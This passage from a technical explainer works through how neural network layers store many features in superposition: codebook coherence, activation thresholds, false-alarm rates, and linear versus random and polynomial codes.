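Suppose that each of the pentagon's features is either on or off and that at most two are on. The 16 possible supports are the empty set, five single features and ten pairs. Single features give vectors of length 1, neighbouring pairs give length 1.618, and the other pairs give length 0.618. All 16 points are different, so a decoder that compares h with every permitted sum can identify the support. But the closest two points, w_1 + w_3 and w_2, are 0.382 apart, so the decoding radius for sums is 0.191, about a third of the radius for single directions.

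The distance between directions doesn't predict the distance between sums in other codebooks either:

| Codebook | Largest signed overlap | Coherence | Minimum distance between directions | Most features on at once | Minimum distance between sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair in 1 dimension | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Three directions 120° apart in 2 dimensions | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.73 | 2 | 1 |
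| Pentagon in 2 dimensions | 0.309 | 0.809 | 1.18 | 2 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.27 | 13 | 1 |

The opposite pair has the best-separated directions in the table and the worst-separated sums.

The random codebook does much better. Its minimum distance of 1, the largest possible, comes from inputs that differ in a single feature. Inputs that differ in more features are almost certainly further apart. For Gaussian random vectors, *Weighted Superimposed Codes and Constrained Integer Compressed Sensing* derives a bound on the chance that a combination of m directions with nonzero whole-number weights is shorter than δ. The chance is at most

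exp(−(d/2)(ln(m/δ²) + δ²/m − 1)).

Two inputs that each have 13 active features, with none in common, differ in 26 places. With m = 26, δ = 1 and d = 1,000, the bound is about 10⁻⁴⁹⁹. There are only about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 26 directions and give each a plus or minus sign, so a pair of sums this close almost certainly doesn't exist. Inputs that differ in fewer places are also very unlikely to have sums that close.

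### When sparse inputs have different sums

If feature values can vary continuously, x and x′ can be as close as we like, so the smallest distance between their sums is zero for every codebook. We should instead divide the distance between the sums by the distance between the inputs. The difference z = x − x′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, so we measure the smallest value of ‖Wz‖/‖z‖ over all such nonzero z.

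The ratio is above zero exactly when every 2k columns of W are linearly independent, meaning that no combination of them equals zero unless all its weights are zero. The same condition lets an unrestricted decoder recover the input when there is no noise. If x and x′ produced the same h, then Wz would be zero for z = x − x′, and z would have to be zero because the columns are independent.

The pentagon satisfies the condition for one active feature because no two of its directions lie on the same line. Two active features would require every four columns to be linearly independent, which is impossible in a plane. The relation w_1 − 0.618 w_2 + w_3 = 0 is the failure we found above.

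Restricting the feature values can make inputs unique without this condition. The pentagon's 16 sums are all different when each feature is either on or off. Inputs are also unique in the colour example of Ivanitskiy and colleagues when at most two colours are active and feature values can't be negative. The three colour directions cancel only when they have equal weights, so two different inputs could give the same sum only if they differed by the same amount in every colour. One of them would then need all three colours active, which isn't permitted.

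Checking the condition directly is usually impractical. With 10,000 features and 13 active, there are about 2.4 × 10⁷⁷ groups of 26 columns to check. Random directions satisfy the condition with probability 1 when 2k ≤ d, but a trained network's directions aren't random. The coherence μ provides a quick test. If (2k − 1)μ is below 1, then in the matrix of inner products for any 2k columns, each diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This makes the matrix invertible, so the columns are independent. The test is sufficient but conservative. A coherence of 0.19 passes only for k up to 3, and passing for k = 13 requires a coherence below 0.04.

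### Why a unique answer can still be hard to read

Linear independence guarantees that only one sufficiently sparse x fits h, but it doesn't provide an efficient way to find that x. A general search would try all 1.6 × 10⁴² possible supports in our example. A simple readout can fail even when a search would succeed. In the pentagon with on-or-off features, comparing h with all 16 sums gives the right answer, but taking five separate inner products gives an inactive feature the largest reading. Basis pursuit avoids the full search, but it needs a stronger condition on W, the null space property, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe as difficult to verify for a given matrix.

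Independence doesn't guarantee tolerance to noise, because independent columns can still be nearly dependent. If we spread 10,000 directions evenly over half a circle, no two lie on the same line, so without noise two dimensions are enough to identify any single active feature and its value. But neighbouring directions are only 0.0003 apart, and an error half that size can change which one is nearest.

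The smallest value σ of the ratio ‖Wz‖/‖z‖ measures this sensitivity. If noise of length at most ε is added to h, any input with at most k active features that fits the noisy h to within ε differs from the true input by at most 2ε/σ. For the half-circle with one active feature, σ is about 0.0002, so the error in x can be about 9,000 times as large as the noise. For 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions with 13 active features, σ is about 0.2 or more by standard estimates for random matrices, so the error is at most about ten times the noise.

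## Setting the activation threshold

A single layer can't search for the sparse x that best fits h, so we return to the simpler readout from Elhage and colleagues' toy network:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Once the feature directions are fixed, only b is left to choose. In our example of 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, a good choice of b lets us identify the active features whenever there are four or fewer, and nearly always when there are 13.

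### What a negative bias does

The entries of WᵀWx are the readings ⟨w_i, h⟩. Setting every entry of b to −θ makes θ the activation threshold. The output for feature i is then zero when its reading is θ or less, and the reading minus θ otherwise.

With θ = 0.5 and interference of 0.11, the typical size with 13 active features, an inactive feature has a reading of 0.11 and an output of 0, so the threshold removes its interference. An active feature with value 1 has a reading of 1.11 and an output of 0.61. This output still includes the interference of 0.11, and the threshold has also reduced it by 0.5.

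Doubling the outputs makes up for the shrinkage, but it also doubles the interference on active features, from 0.61 to 1.22. The network can do this without an extra step because, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out, multiplying W by √α and b by α multiplies every output by α. If α is wrong, the right features still appear in the outputs, but their values are all too small or all too large.

Their illustration stores 50 features in 25 dimensions, using an equiangular tight frame in which every overlap is 1/7 or −1/7. With six features active, an inactive feature's reading can't exceed 6/7, so setting θ = 6/7 prevents false positives. All six active readings in the illustration are above 6/7, so the threshold picks out exactly the active features. Subtracting θ from their readings and multiplying by 7/3 brings the values back to around 1. Other sets of six would fail, because an active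 reading can be as low as 1 − 5/7 = 2/7.

Training produces a similar compromise. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) trained a version of this network with separate matrices for encoding and decoding. With 512 features, each active 4.5% of the time with a value between 0 and 1, the trained network multiplied each feature's own value by about 1.29 and added a bias of about −0.18. Ignoring interference, a value of 1 becomes 1.11, a value of 0.62 stays the same, and anything below 0.14 becomes 0.

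### A threshold that works for every input

Suppose that each feature is either on, with value 1, or off, and that at most k are on. As we saw, the reading of a feature that is off is then at most kμ, where μ is the coherence. The reading of a feature that is on is 1 plus at most k − 1 overlaps, none below −μ, so it is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ. One threshold separates the two cases for every support if

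kμ < 1 − (k − 1)μ, which is the same as (2k − 1)μ < 1.

The previous section used this inequality to test for unique sums. A codebook that satisfies it can also be read with one inner product per feature.

A random codebook with a coherence μ of 0.19 allows up to k = 3 active features. With three active, inactive features read at most 0.57 and active ones at least 0.62, so the threshold has to fall between those values, and 1/2 is too low. *Linear-Readout Floors and Threshold Recovery in Computation in Superposition* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves the guarantee for a threshold of 1/2, which requires kμ < 1/2 and so covers only two active features with this codebook. Noise from other sources tightens that requirement to kμ + ν < 1/2, where ν is the most that the noise can change any reading. A codebook that reached the Welch bound of 0.030 would allow 17 active features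 with the best threshold.

Limits based on coherence are cautious, but Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test:

1. For each feature i, add up its k largest positive overlaps. The total, P_i, is the highest reading the feature can have while it is off.
2. Add up the sizes of its k − 1 most negative overlaps. If this total is N_i, the lowest reading the feature can have while it is on is 1 − N_i.
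3. Check that P_i + N_i < 1 for every feature.

If the check succeeds, setting feature i's threshold to P_i gives the right answer for every support. If it fails for some feature, that feature's reading under one support where it is off is at least as high as its reading under another where it is on, so no threshold is right for both. The check only requires sorting each row of WᵀW, so it is practical even for 10,000 features.

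For three directions 120 degrees apart, all overlaps are −1/2. With k = 2, P_i is 0 and N_i is 1/2, so the readout works for any two features, although the coherence guarantees only one. The pentagon fails at k = 2 because P_i + N_i is 0.309 + 0.309 + 0.809 = 1.43, which exceeds 1. For our random codebook, P_i + N_i for a typical feature is about 0.80 at k = 4 and about 1.01 at k = 5. At k = 4 it is almost certainly below 1 for all 10,000 features, so the exact limit is four active features, one more than the coherence guarantees.

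Ivanitskiy and colleagues also prove how this limit grows with d for two kinds of codebook. The first is a real equiangular tight frame with n > d + 1. Every overlap in it is μ or −μ, so a feature with at least k positive and k − 1 negative overlaps has P_i + N_i = (2k − 1)μ, and the coherence condition becomes exact. The main step of the proof is that such a feature always exists, because at most one direction in the frame can have overlaps split very unevenly between positive and negative. The largest k is 1/μ rounded up to a whole number, then halved and rounded down. For the frame with 50 features in 25 dimensions, 1/μ is 7, so the readout handles any three active features. When n is much larger than d, 1/μ is close to √d, so the limit grows as √d.

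The second kind has Gaussian random directions. With probability at least 90%, the limit is at least of order √(d/log n), provided that n ≥ d ≥ 100. This is because the largest overlaps are of order √(log n/d), so it takes at least about √(d/log n) of them to add up to 1. The limit also can't grow faster than √d. About half of a feature's overlaps are larger than 0.67/√d in absolute value, so the absolute values of about 1.5√d of them can add up to 1. The theorem's constants are loose, so in our example it guarantees only one active feature, while the exact test allows four.

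### A threshold that works for nearly every input

For most supports, the overlaps between random directions partly cancel, leaving interference that is close to normally distributed with a standard deviation of √(k/d). Li and colleagues show that for Gaussian directions, once h is known, the readings of the inactive features are independent normal variables with a standard deviation of ‖h‖/√d.

A normal variable with variance k/d exceeds 1/2 with probability at most e^(−d/8k). With n features, the expected number that wrongly exceed a threshold of 1/2 is therefore at most ne^(−d/8k), which is below 1 when

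d > 8k ln n.

For n = 10,000 and d = 1,000, this allows 13 active features. The bound overstates the number of errors. Calculating directly from the normal distribution gives about 0.06 wrongly reported features per input at k = 13, so roughly 94% of inputs have no errors.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a version of this for fixed directions that needn't be random. Each feature is on with probability p, independently of the others. The codebook has to be nearly tight, which keeps the total squared overlap low, and its coherence has to be well below 1/log n. The readout then recovers the whole support with high probability when the expected number of active features, k = pn, is at most of order d/log n. For unit directions, their bias is

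b_i = −1/2 − p Σ_{j≠i} ⟨w_i, w_j⟩.

The second term subtracts the average interference, leaving a sum of independent terms with mean zero. In a tight frame, the variance of this sum is at most k/d, and no term is larger than μ. Bernstein's inequality bounds the chance that such a sum is large, so each feature is very unlikely to be wrong. Adding the error probabilities over all n features gives the theorem.

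The low-coherence condition is needed because a single large overlap could otherwise account for much of the interference. The condition also makes the theorem's explicit constants weak for layers of ordinary size. In our example, the theorem guarantees recovering the support 90% of the time only if the coherence is below about 0.06, so it doesn't apply to a random codebook with a coherence of 0.19. Even at the Welch bound, it would cover only five active features on average.

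Recovering values is harder than recovering the support. By the same theorem, after doubling the outputs, every value is within δ of the true one if k is at most of order δ²d/log n. For an error of at most 0.1, this allows about a hundredth as many active features as support recovery does.

The number of stored features matters much less because it affects the limit on active features only through its logarithm. Borobia and colleagues prove that a threshold of 1/2 can recover random sets of up to order d/log d active features even when n = d². By the estimate above, storing a million features instead of 10,000 in our 1,000 dimensions would lower the number that can be active at once from 13 to 9.

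A linear readout can't remove the interference in this way, even if its readout vectors differ from the feature directions. Borobia and colleagues show that if each feature's own value passes through at full strength, the average squared interference is at least p(1 − p)(n − d)/d. In our example, this means a typical error of at least 0.108, only slightly below the 0.114 that random directions give, so almost all the improvement has to come from the threshold.

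At d = 1,000 the worst-case and typical-case limits are about the same size, so a codebook at the Welch bound could guarantee 17 features even though the typical-case estimate for random directions is only 13. But the typical-case limit grows faster. With 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions, the guarantee would be about 53 features and the typical-case estimate about 108.

### False alarms and misses

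A threshold can wrongly report an inactive feature (a false alarm) or leave out an active one (a miss). The table gives the average number of each per input in our example with 13 active features, treating interference as normally distributed.

| Threshold θ | False alarms per input | Misses per input | Output for an active feature without interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43 | almost none | 0.7 |
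| 0.4 | 2.3 | almost none | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.00003 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.0007 | 0.002 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | almost none | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | almost none | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | almost none | 2.3 | 0.1 |

If the threshold is too low, many inactive features appear with tiny values. At θ = 0.3, these false alarms have an average output of about 0.035, compared with 0.7 for an active feature. A threshold that is too high makes some active features output zero and leaves the rest with small values that vary widely between inputs. At θ = 0.9, interference of 0.11 can double an active feature's output or reduce it to zero.

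At θ = 0.5, false alarms outnumber misses by almost 2,000 to 1. An inactive feature is about as unlikely to be misread as an active one, but there are 9,987 inactive features and only 13 active ones. Raising the threshold to 0.6 reduces the share of inputs with any error from about 1 in 17 to about 1 in 400.

The best threshold is where a feature with that reading is equally likely to be on or off. If σ is the spread of the interference and p is the probability that the feature is on, this happens when

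(1 − p)e^(−θ²/2σ²) = pe^(−(1−θ)²/2σ²).

Taking logarithms gives

θ = 1/2 + σ² ln((1 − p)/p).

With σ² = 0.013 and p = 0.0013, θ is 0.59. If a miss counts 100 times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold falls by σ² ln 100, to about 0.53.

The best threshold rises as the number of dimensions falls, because σ² grows. Li and colleagues derive the number of dimensions needed to compute functions of several features, and their formula also covers detecting a single feature. For large n and k, choosing the best threshold reduces the requirement from 8k ln n to about 2k(√(ln n) + √(ln k))². For our 10,000 features with 13 active, the best threshold is 0.65, and the requirement falls from about 960 dimensions to about 560. But the formula describes the limit of very large networks, and with 560 dimensions about a fifth of inputs would still produce an error.

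Minimising squared error favours a lower threshold than any of these. Cowsik and colleagues split the error into a part from false alarms on inactive features and a part from shrinkage of active ones. At low thresholds, false alarms are common but small, while shrinkage affects every active value. Their analysis puts θ at roughly σ√(2 ln(1/p)), which balances the two parts as features become sparse. For our example with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, σ can be as low as 0.062, which gives a threshold of about 0.23. The readout would then produce about one false alarm per input, with an average size of only about 0.015.

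Cowsik and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining error lies in the values of active features, not in which features the network detects. Replacing ReLU with a different function of each reading wouldn't help much, because once interference has altered a reading, the signal can't be recovered exactly from that reading alone. In the sparse limit, changing the function reduces the error by at most a logarithmic factor.

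### Features that differ in strength or frequency

All these thresholds assume that an active feature has a value of 1. Ivanitskiy and colleagues make that assumption because no threshold can separate an arbitrarily weak feature from interference. If active values range from v to 1, the worst-case condition becomes (2k − 1)μ < v. With a coherence μ of 0.19, a threshold is guaranteed to separate active features as weak as 0.5 from inactive ones only when one feature is active at a time. In the typical case with 13 active features, a threshold of 0.5 detects a feature with value 0.3 only about 3% of the time.

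Strong features cause the opposite problem by adding interference to the other features. If one of the 13 active features has a value of 5, the spread of the interference rises from 0.11 to 0.19, and a threshold of 0.5 gives about 47 false alarms instead of 0.06. These false alarms occur together whenever the strong feature is present, mostly among features whose directions overlap with its direction.

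Having more active features has a similar effect. A threshold of 0.59 is best when 13 features are active, but with 25 active it produces about one false alarm per input. A fixed threshold therefore has to be high enough for the inputs with the most active features, which means missing weak features on the others.

The columns of W in a trained network also differ in length. This readout uses the same columns to store and read features, so a feature with value 1 contributes ‖w_i‖² to its own reading, and its threshold should be about half of that. A feature whose column has length 0.6 contributes only 0.36, so the readout would usually miss it if every feature had a threshold of 0.5.

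The threshold also has to account for the average interference. If all the directions share a small component that adds 0.03 to every overlap, thirteen active features raise every inactive reading by 0.39. A threshold of 0.5 then gives about 1,700 false alarms at once. The second term in Ivanitskiy and colleagues' bias corrects this by subtracting 0.39 from every reading.

Rarer features need higher thresholds, because the rarer a feature is, the more likely a given reading is to be a false alarm. With σ² = 0.013, the formula above gives a threshold of 0.53 for a feature active on one input in ten and 0.68 for one active on one input in a million. A single threshold for both would either miss the common feature too often or report the rare one too often when it is absent. The network can use a different threshold for each feature because b has a separate entry for each.

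### Why the threshold doesn't describe a ball

The decoding radius defines a ball around w_i in which w_i is the nearest codeword. The vectors that pass the threshold instead form a half-space, which contains every h on one side of the flat boundary ⟨w_i, h⟩ = θ. This boundary is perpendicular to w_i and lies at distance 1 − θ from w_i.

The readout can still detect feature i when 12 other active features put h well outside the decoding radius, because the half-space extends far beyond the ball. Almost all of the vector those features add is parallel to the half-space's boundary.

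In the direction opposite to w_i, the half-space extends less far from w_i than the ball does. If an error of length 0.6 points in that direction, then h is 0.4w_i. The nearest codeword is still w_i, because the error is within the decoding radius, but the reading is only 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 misses the feature. Raising the threshold to prevent false alarms further reduces the tolerance for errors in this direction.

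The half-space also has no outer limit. A vector of length 10 in a random direction has readings with a spread of 0.32, so at θ = 0.5 it triggers about 570 features, even though it isn't close to any of their directions. Bounded-distance decoding, which returns a codeword only when h lies within a fixed radius of it, would return none of them.

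## Choosing between linear, random and other codebooks

The examples so far have mostly used random directions, but engineers usually prefer linear codes, which are easier to describe, check and sometimes decode. In a linear code, however, the sum of two codewords is also a codeword, so two active features might look like a third that is absent. Whether this happens depends on how the codewords become activations and which nonlinearity the network applies to them.

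### What linearity makes easier

With a linear code, we only have to write down 14 codewords to give each of our 10,000 features its own, because sums of the 14 provide 16,384. If each codeword has 1,000 bits, the 14 take up 14,000 bits, while 10,000 independent codewords take up 10 million. A construction from *Optimal epsilon-biased sets with just a little randomness* (2012) takes even less space. Its codeword for a message x is x followed by αx, where α is one random element of a large finite field (a finite number system in which division works). For our sizes, α has 986 bits.

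Linearity also makes the minimum distance easier to find. The binary sum of any two codewords is also a codeword, and it has a 1 in each position where the two differ. The minimum distance therefore equals the minimum weight, the smallest number of 1s in any nonzero codeword. For the (7,4) Hamming code, we can count the 1s in the 15 nonzero codewords instead of comparing 120 pairs.

Decoding is easy if there are no errors, since the message is the solution to a set of linear equations. With errors, the difficulty depends on the code. Three parity sums were enough to find a flipped bit in the Hamming code, but Raviv (2024) notes in *Linear Codes for Hyperdimensional Computing* that decoding a random linear code with errors is NP-hard, so no known algorithm stays fast as the messages get longer. The difficulty comes from the computation, not from poorly separated codewords. Random linear codes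 approach the highest rate that a noisy channel allows, as codes with independently drawn codewords do (Li, 2025, *Capacity-Achieving Codes with Inverse-Ackermann-Depth Encoders*).

These advantages matter less in a neural network than in engineering. A layer that stores 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions has 10 million entries in W whether or not they follow a pattern. It also has a readout for every feature, so it already compares h with every codeword. Parity checks also aren't a natural operation for a neuron. A parity check tests whether a count is odd or even, and a single neuron with a threshold can't compute that even for two inputs.

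Raviv does use the fact that sums of codewords are codewords. His subject, hyperdimensional computing, represents objects as long vectors and combines them with simple arithmetic. If we represent a red square and a blue circle by adding the vectors for "red", "square", "blue" and "circle", we get the same result as for a blue square and a red circle. Raviv instead takes the binary sum of "red" and "square" to make one codeword for "red square", does the same for "blue circle", and adds the two results as real vectors. Because the code is linear, the combined codewords overlap as little as the original ones. Splitting "red square" back into its parts only requires solving a set of linear equations, which his program usually did in under a second.

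### When two features add up to a third

In the code {000, 011, 101, 110}, let 000 mean that no feature is active, and let A = 011, B = 101 and C = 110 represent three features. If we add each position modulo 2, A + B = C, since the ones in the last position cancel.

Activations add as real numbers, so if the bits are activations, A + B is 112 and not 110. But the inner product of 112 with C is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, the same as the inner product of C with itself. Any threshold that detects C when it is active alone will also falsely detect C when only A and B are active.

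The same thing happens in every linear code with 0/1 activations. Where exactly one of two codewords has a 1, their real sum and binary sum are both 1. Where both have a 1, the real sum is 2 but the binary sum is 0, so that position adds nothing to the reading of the third codeword, which is the binary sum of the other two. The third codeword's reading therefore always equals its number of ones, just as it does when that codeword is active alone.

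In this small example, using (1, 1, −1)/2 as the readout vector for C would solve the problem. C alone would then give 1, and A + B would give 0. This works because A, B and C are linearly independent, but features can't all be linearly independent when there are more features than dimensions.

Changing the activations also works. If we write each 0 as 1 and each 1 as −1, then A = (1, −1, −1), B = (−1, 1, −1) and C = (−1, −1, 1). A + B is (0, 0, −2), and its inner product with C is −2. The table gives all the readings for these vectors, which are not rescaled to unit length.

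| Active features | 0/1 activations | Readings of A, B, C | ±1 activations | Readings of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | (1, 1, 0) | 1, 1, 2 | (−1, −1, 1) | −1, −1, 3 |
| A and B | (1, 1, 2) | 3, 3, 2 | (0, 0, −2) | 2, 2, −2 |
| A, B and C | (2, 2, 2) | 4, 4, 4 | (−1, −1, −1) | 1, 1, 1 |

With ±1 directions, active features always have a reading of at least 1 and inactive ones have a reading of at most 0, so a threshold of 1/2 separates them whichever features are active. The word 000 becomes (1, 1, 1) instead of the zero vector. We can leave it out or use it for a fourth feature. If we use it, the four directions point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

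The ±1 version avoids the problem because binary addition becomes entry-by-entry multiplication, and the layer only adds its feature vectors. Multiplying A and B this way gives (−1, −1, 1), which is C. The code is still closed, but under products instead of sums.

### How a nonlinearity brings the problem back

A nonlinear function of a sum can contain products. One example is the majority function, which Raviv lists among the common ways to combine vectors in hyperdimensional computing. In each position, it outputs the value that at least two of its three inputs have. For ±1 inputs,

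majority(x, y, z) = (x + y + z − xyz)/2.

If all three inputs are 1, this gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1. If two are 1 and one is −1, it gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Reversing all the input signs reverses the sign of the result, which covers the other cases.

In a Hadamard code, the d codewords of length d are perpendicular in ±1 form, and the entrywise product of any of them is again a codeword. In the code of length 4, let x = (1, 1, 1, 1), y = (1, 1, −1, −1) and z = (1, −1, 1, −1). Their product xyz is the fourth codeword, (1, −1, −1, 1). A codeword's reading is its inner product with the stored vector, divided by 4 so that a codeword stored alone has a reading of 1. If the stored vector is the plain sum x + y + z, the reading for xyz is zero, so there is no error. If it is instead the majority sign in each position, (1, 1, 1, −1), the readings are 1/2 for each of x, y and z and −1/2 for xyz.

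A negative reading does no harm unless the codebook also contains the complement of xyz, which is (−1, 1, 1, −1). Engineers often add complements because they double the number of codewords and leave the minimum distance between unit directions at 1.41. But the complement's reading is +1/2, as high as those of the three active features. A better decoder wouldn't help, because any three of these four codewords produce the same vector. If v is the complement, the majority equals (x + y + z + v)/2, which is symmetric in all four codewords.

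ReLU needs only two active features to cause the same confusion. The ReLU in our readout acts on the readings, after the inner products, and creates no products of codewords. A ReLU applied to each neuron does. For two ±1 codewords,

ReLU(x + y) = (1 + x + y + xy)/2.

With y and z from the same example, y + z is (2, 0, 0, −2), which ReLU turns into (2, 0, 0, 0). The reading is then 1/2 for y, for z and also for their product yz = (1, −1, −1, 1), even though yz is inactive. When yz is active alone, ReLU turns it into (1, 0, 0, 1), and its reading is again 1/2, so no threshold on that reading can separate yz being active from y and z being active together.

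### Why random directions avoid the problem

The two formulas also hold for random ±1 codewords, but the product of two or three of them is almost certainly not in the codebook and looks like another random vector. In 1,000 dimensions, its typical overlap with a stored direction is about 0.03, so it adds a little interference to every reading without resembling any particular feature.

Plain sums of random directions are similarly harmless. If we rescale the sum of two directions to unit length, its overlap with a third is typically 1/√d. In our example of 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, there are N = 5 × 10¹¹ ways to choose a pair and a third direction. The largest overlap among all of them is about

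√(2 ln N / d) = 0.23.

This formula's result is slightly too high, and the normal distribution gives 0.22. The plain sum is 1.41 times as long, so an inactive feature can have a reading of up to about 0.33. That is still well below a fully active feature's reading of 1. In a linear code with 0/1 activations, however, the third feature has a reading of 1 after the same rescaling.

### Linear codes with low coherence

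Linear codes can also use ±1 directions, so comparing a random codebook with ±1 directions to a linear one with 0/1 activations isn't entirely fair. The overlap of two ±1 codewords, rescaled to unit length, is 1 minus twice the fraction of positions in which they differ, so codewords that differ in half their positions are perpendicular. *Explicit Almost-Optimal ε-Balanced Codes via Free Expander Walks* (Hsieh, Mohanty and Zhang, 2026) calls a code ε-balanced if every pair of codewords differs in a fraction of positions between (1 − ε)/2 and (1 + ε)/2. Such a code has a coherence of at most ε.

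*Unique Decoding of Explicit ε-balanced Codes Near the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound* (2020) points out that for a linear code, we only have to check the weight of each nonzero codeword. For example, the binary sums of 111010, 111001, 010111 and 001111 form a linear code with fifteen nonzero codewords, each with either two or four ones. Any two codewords therefore differ in two or four of their six positions, so every overlap is 1/3 or −1/3. This gives 16 directions in six dimensions with a coherence equal to the Welch bound, so the code is also an equiangular tight frame.

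Larger linear codes can have low coherence without such careful design. Raviv shows that a random linear code has coherence no worse than that of independently chosen codewords, with a better bound on the chance of a bad choice. For independent codewords, he has to add up the chances of a large overlap over all pairs, but many pairs in a linear code have the same overlap, so he can add them up over single codewords instead. A random linear code with 16,384 codewords has at most 16,383 different overlaps, while 10,000 independent directions form 50 million pairs, any of which could have a large overlap. In 1,000 dimensions, the linear code's coherence is typically about 0.13, compared with 0.18 for the independent directions.

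The difference matters less than it seems, because pairs other than the codebook's worst one also cause interference. By the exact threshold test in the previous section, both codebooks guarantee correct readings for only up to four active features at once.

To do much better, we need a codebook with more structure. Hsieh and colleagues build explicit balanced codes whose rate is close to ε², about the best possible. They start with a code that is only roughly balanced and multiply together the entries reached by a walk that uses a different expander graph for each step. However, the gap between their rate and ε² closes extremely slowly as ε shrinks, so the theorem is little help for layers of ordinary size.

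An older method, described in *A new method for constructing small-bias spaces from Hermitian codes* (2012), works well at our scale. It combines two codes, and we can apply it to a layer with 1,024 neurons as follows:

1. Divide the neurons into 32 blocks of 32, and number the blocks with the elements t of a finite field that has 32 elements.
2. Give each feature its own polynomial a + bt + ct², with a, b and c from the same field. There are 32³ = 32,768 of these polynomials.
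3. In block t, calculate the polynomial's value, which is one of 32 symbols.
4. Fill the block with the Hadamard codeword of length 32 that corresponds to that symbol.

Two different polynomials of this kind have the same value in at most two blocks. Their codewords are identical in those blocks and perpendicular in all the others, so every overlap is 0, 1/32 or 2/32, and the coherence is 0.0625. The code is linear because adding two of these polynomials gives another one, and the Hadamard codewords add in the same way.

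The overlaps are also never negative, which helps the readout. If k features are fully active, an inactive feature has a reading of at most k/16, and an active one has a reading of at least 1. A suitable threshold therefore identifies the active features correctly for every set of up to 15, compared with up to four for random directions. With 13 active features, any threshold between 0.82 and 0.99 works.

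The guarantee requires a high threshold, because overlaps can't cancel and 13 active features raise the reading of an inactive one by about 0.4 on average. With a high threshold, the readout can miss a feature that is only half active, so the guarantee applies only to features that are either on or off.

### Sparse codewords and the choice of neurons

In step 4, we could instead activate one neuron in each block, using the symbol to choose which one. Each feature then activates 32 of the 1,024 neurons. Kautz and Singleton built superimposed codes this way in 1964. Each block still has 32 perpendicular vectors to choose from, so after rescaling to unit length, the sparse codebook is the dense one rotated within each block. All the inner products are therefore the same as before.

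The two versions have the same coherence, minimum distance and thresholds, but a nonlinearity on the neurons affects them differently. In the dense version, ReLU(x + y) gives the codeword xy, which belongs to another feature, the same reading as x and y. In the sparse version, no activation is negative, so ReLU changes nothing. Even if each neuron is capped at the level one feature produces, an active feature keeps all 32 of its neurons at that level, and the readings of inactive features can only fall. The binary sum of two sparse codewords can't be a codeword because it has at least 60 active neurons instead of 32.

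We can't judge a codebook from WᵀW alone if a nonlinearity acts before the readout. Applying the same rotation to every feature direction leaves WᵀW unchanged but changes which neurons respond to each feature.

Sparse codewords chosen at random are less well separated. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* describes each feature's code as a set of neurons and recommends larger sets, because each shared neuron is then a smaller part of the code. A calculation for 10,000 features and 1,000 neurons supports this. With five neurons per feature, the worst pair typically shares three, an overlap of 0.6. With 32, it shares nine or ten, an overlap of about 0.3. But sets that are too large share many neurons on average. At 200 neurons per feature, the average overlap is 0.2.

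### Comparing the codebooks

The table compares codebooks about the same size as the one in our example. "Guaranteed features" is the largest number of on-or-off features that can be active at once, whichever ones they are, with a separate threshold for each feature still identifying them correctly. The two polynomial codebooks have 32,768 features in 1,024 dimensions, and the random linear code has 16,384 in 1,000. The others have 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions.

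| Codebook | Coherence | Guaranteed features | Binary sum of two codewords | Length of description | Decoding without checking every codeword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random ±1 directions | 0.18 | 4 | Almost never a codeword | 10 million bits | No known shortcut |
| Random linear code, ±1 | 0.13 | 4 | Always a codeword | 14,000 bits | Hard in general with noise |
| Polynomial code, Hadamard blocks | 0.06 | 15 | Always a codeword | A short rule | Possible |
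| Polynomial code, one neuron per block | 0.06 | 15 | Never a codeword | A short rule | Possible |
| Random sparse code, 32 neurons each | 0.3 | 4 | Almost never a codeword | 2 million bits | No known shortcut |
| Equiangular tight frame | 0.03 | 17 | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |

The last row is hypothetical, since no equiangular tight frame has exactly this size. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use a known correspondence between real equiangular tight frames and strongly regular graphs, which are highly symmetric and exist only for certain numbers of points. A neural network in training can't adjust its number of features to a size for which such a frame exists, but it could still come close to the same coherence.

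The polynomial codes allow faster decoding because three values determine a polynomial. In the sparse version with 13 active features, each block has at most 13 active neurons. Choosing one from each of three blocks gives at most 13³ = 2,197 candidate polynomials, and these include all the active features. A decoder can test those candidates instead of all 32,768. For the dense version, the decoder first has to undo the rotation in each block.

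None of the columns measures whether related features have similar codewords. Such similarity can conflict with error correction, as it did in the neural codes that Curto and colleagues simulated. With 75 neurons, the nearest codeword typically differed in only one neuron, and the decoder recovered fewer than 80% of the codewords exactly. In an example with ten neurons, the distances between codewords correlated at 0.46 with the distances between the stimuli. An equiangular frame is even worse at expressing degrees of similarity, because all its overlaps have the same size. If a network benefits from treating "dog" and "puppy" alike, it may do better with a codebook that places them close together, even though this raises the coherence and makes them harder to tell apart.

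## Rejecting mixtures while detecting single features

Even with a well-separated codebook, a network must handle vectors that lie between two feature directions. Suppose w_1 stands for "the text is in French" and w_2 for "the text mentions a dog", and the two directions are perpendicular. A French sentence about a dog produces w_1 + w_2, and the readout should detect both features and no others. But interference can also make h point between w_1 and w_2 when neither feature is active, and then the readout should detect nothing.

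### Why the two goals conflict

If feature 3 is active and its direction overlaps w_1 and w_2 by 0.03 each, it adds 0.03 to both readings. In the plane of w_1 and w_2, it appears as a short vector pointing midway between them. If a layer passes these readings on, later layers receive slight false evidence of French and of dogs, so removing them helps.

But the plain sum of two active features can point in the same direction as the interference, so only their lengths can distinguish them. The plain sum gives a reading of 1 on each feature, while the unit-length mixture (w_1 + w_2)/√2 gives 0.71. If features are either on or off, a threshold between 0.71 and 1 detects both features in the plain sum and neither in the mixture.

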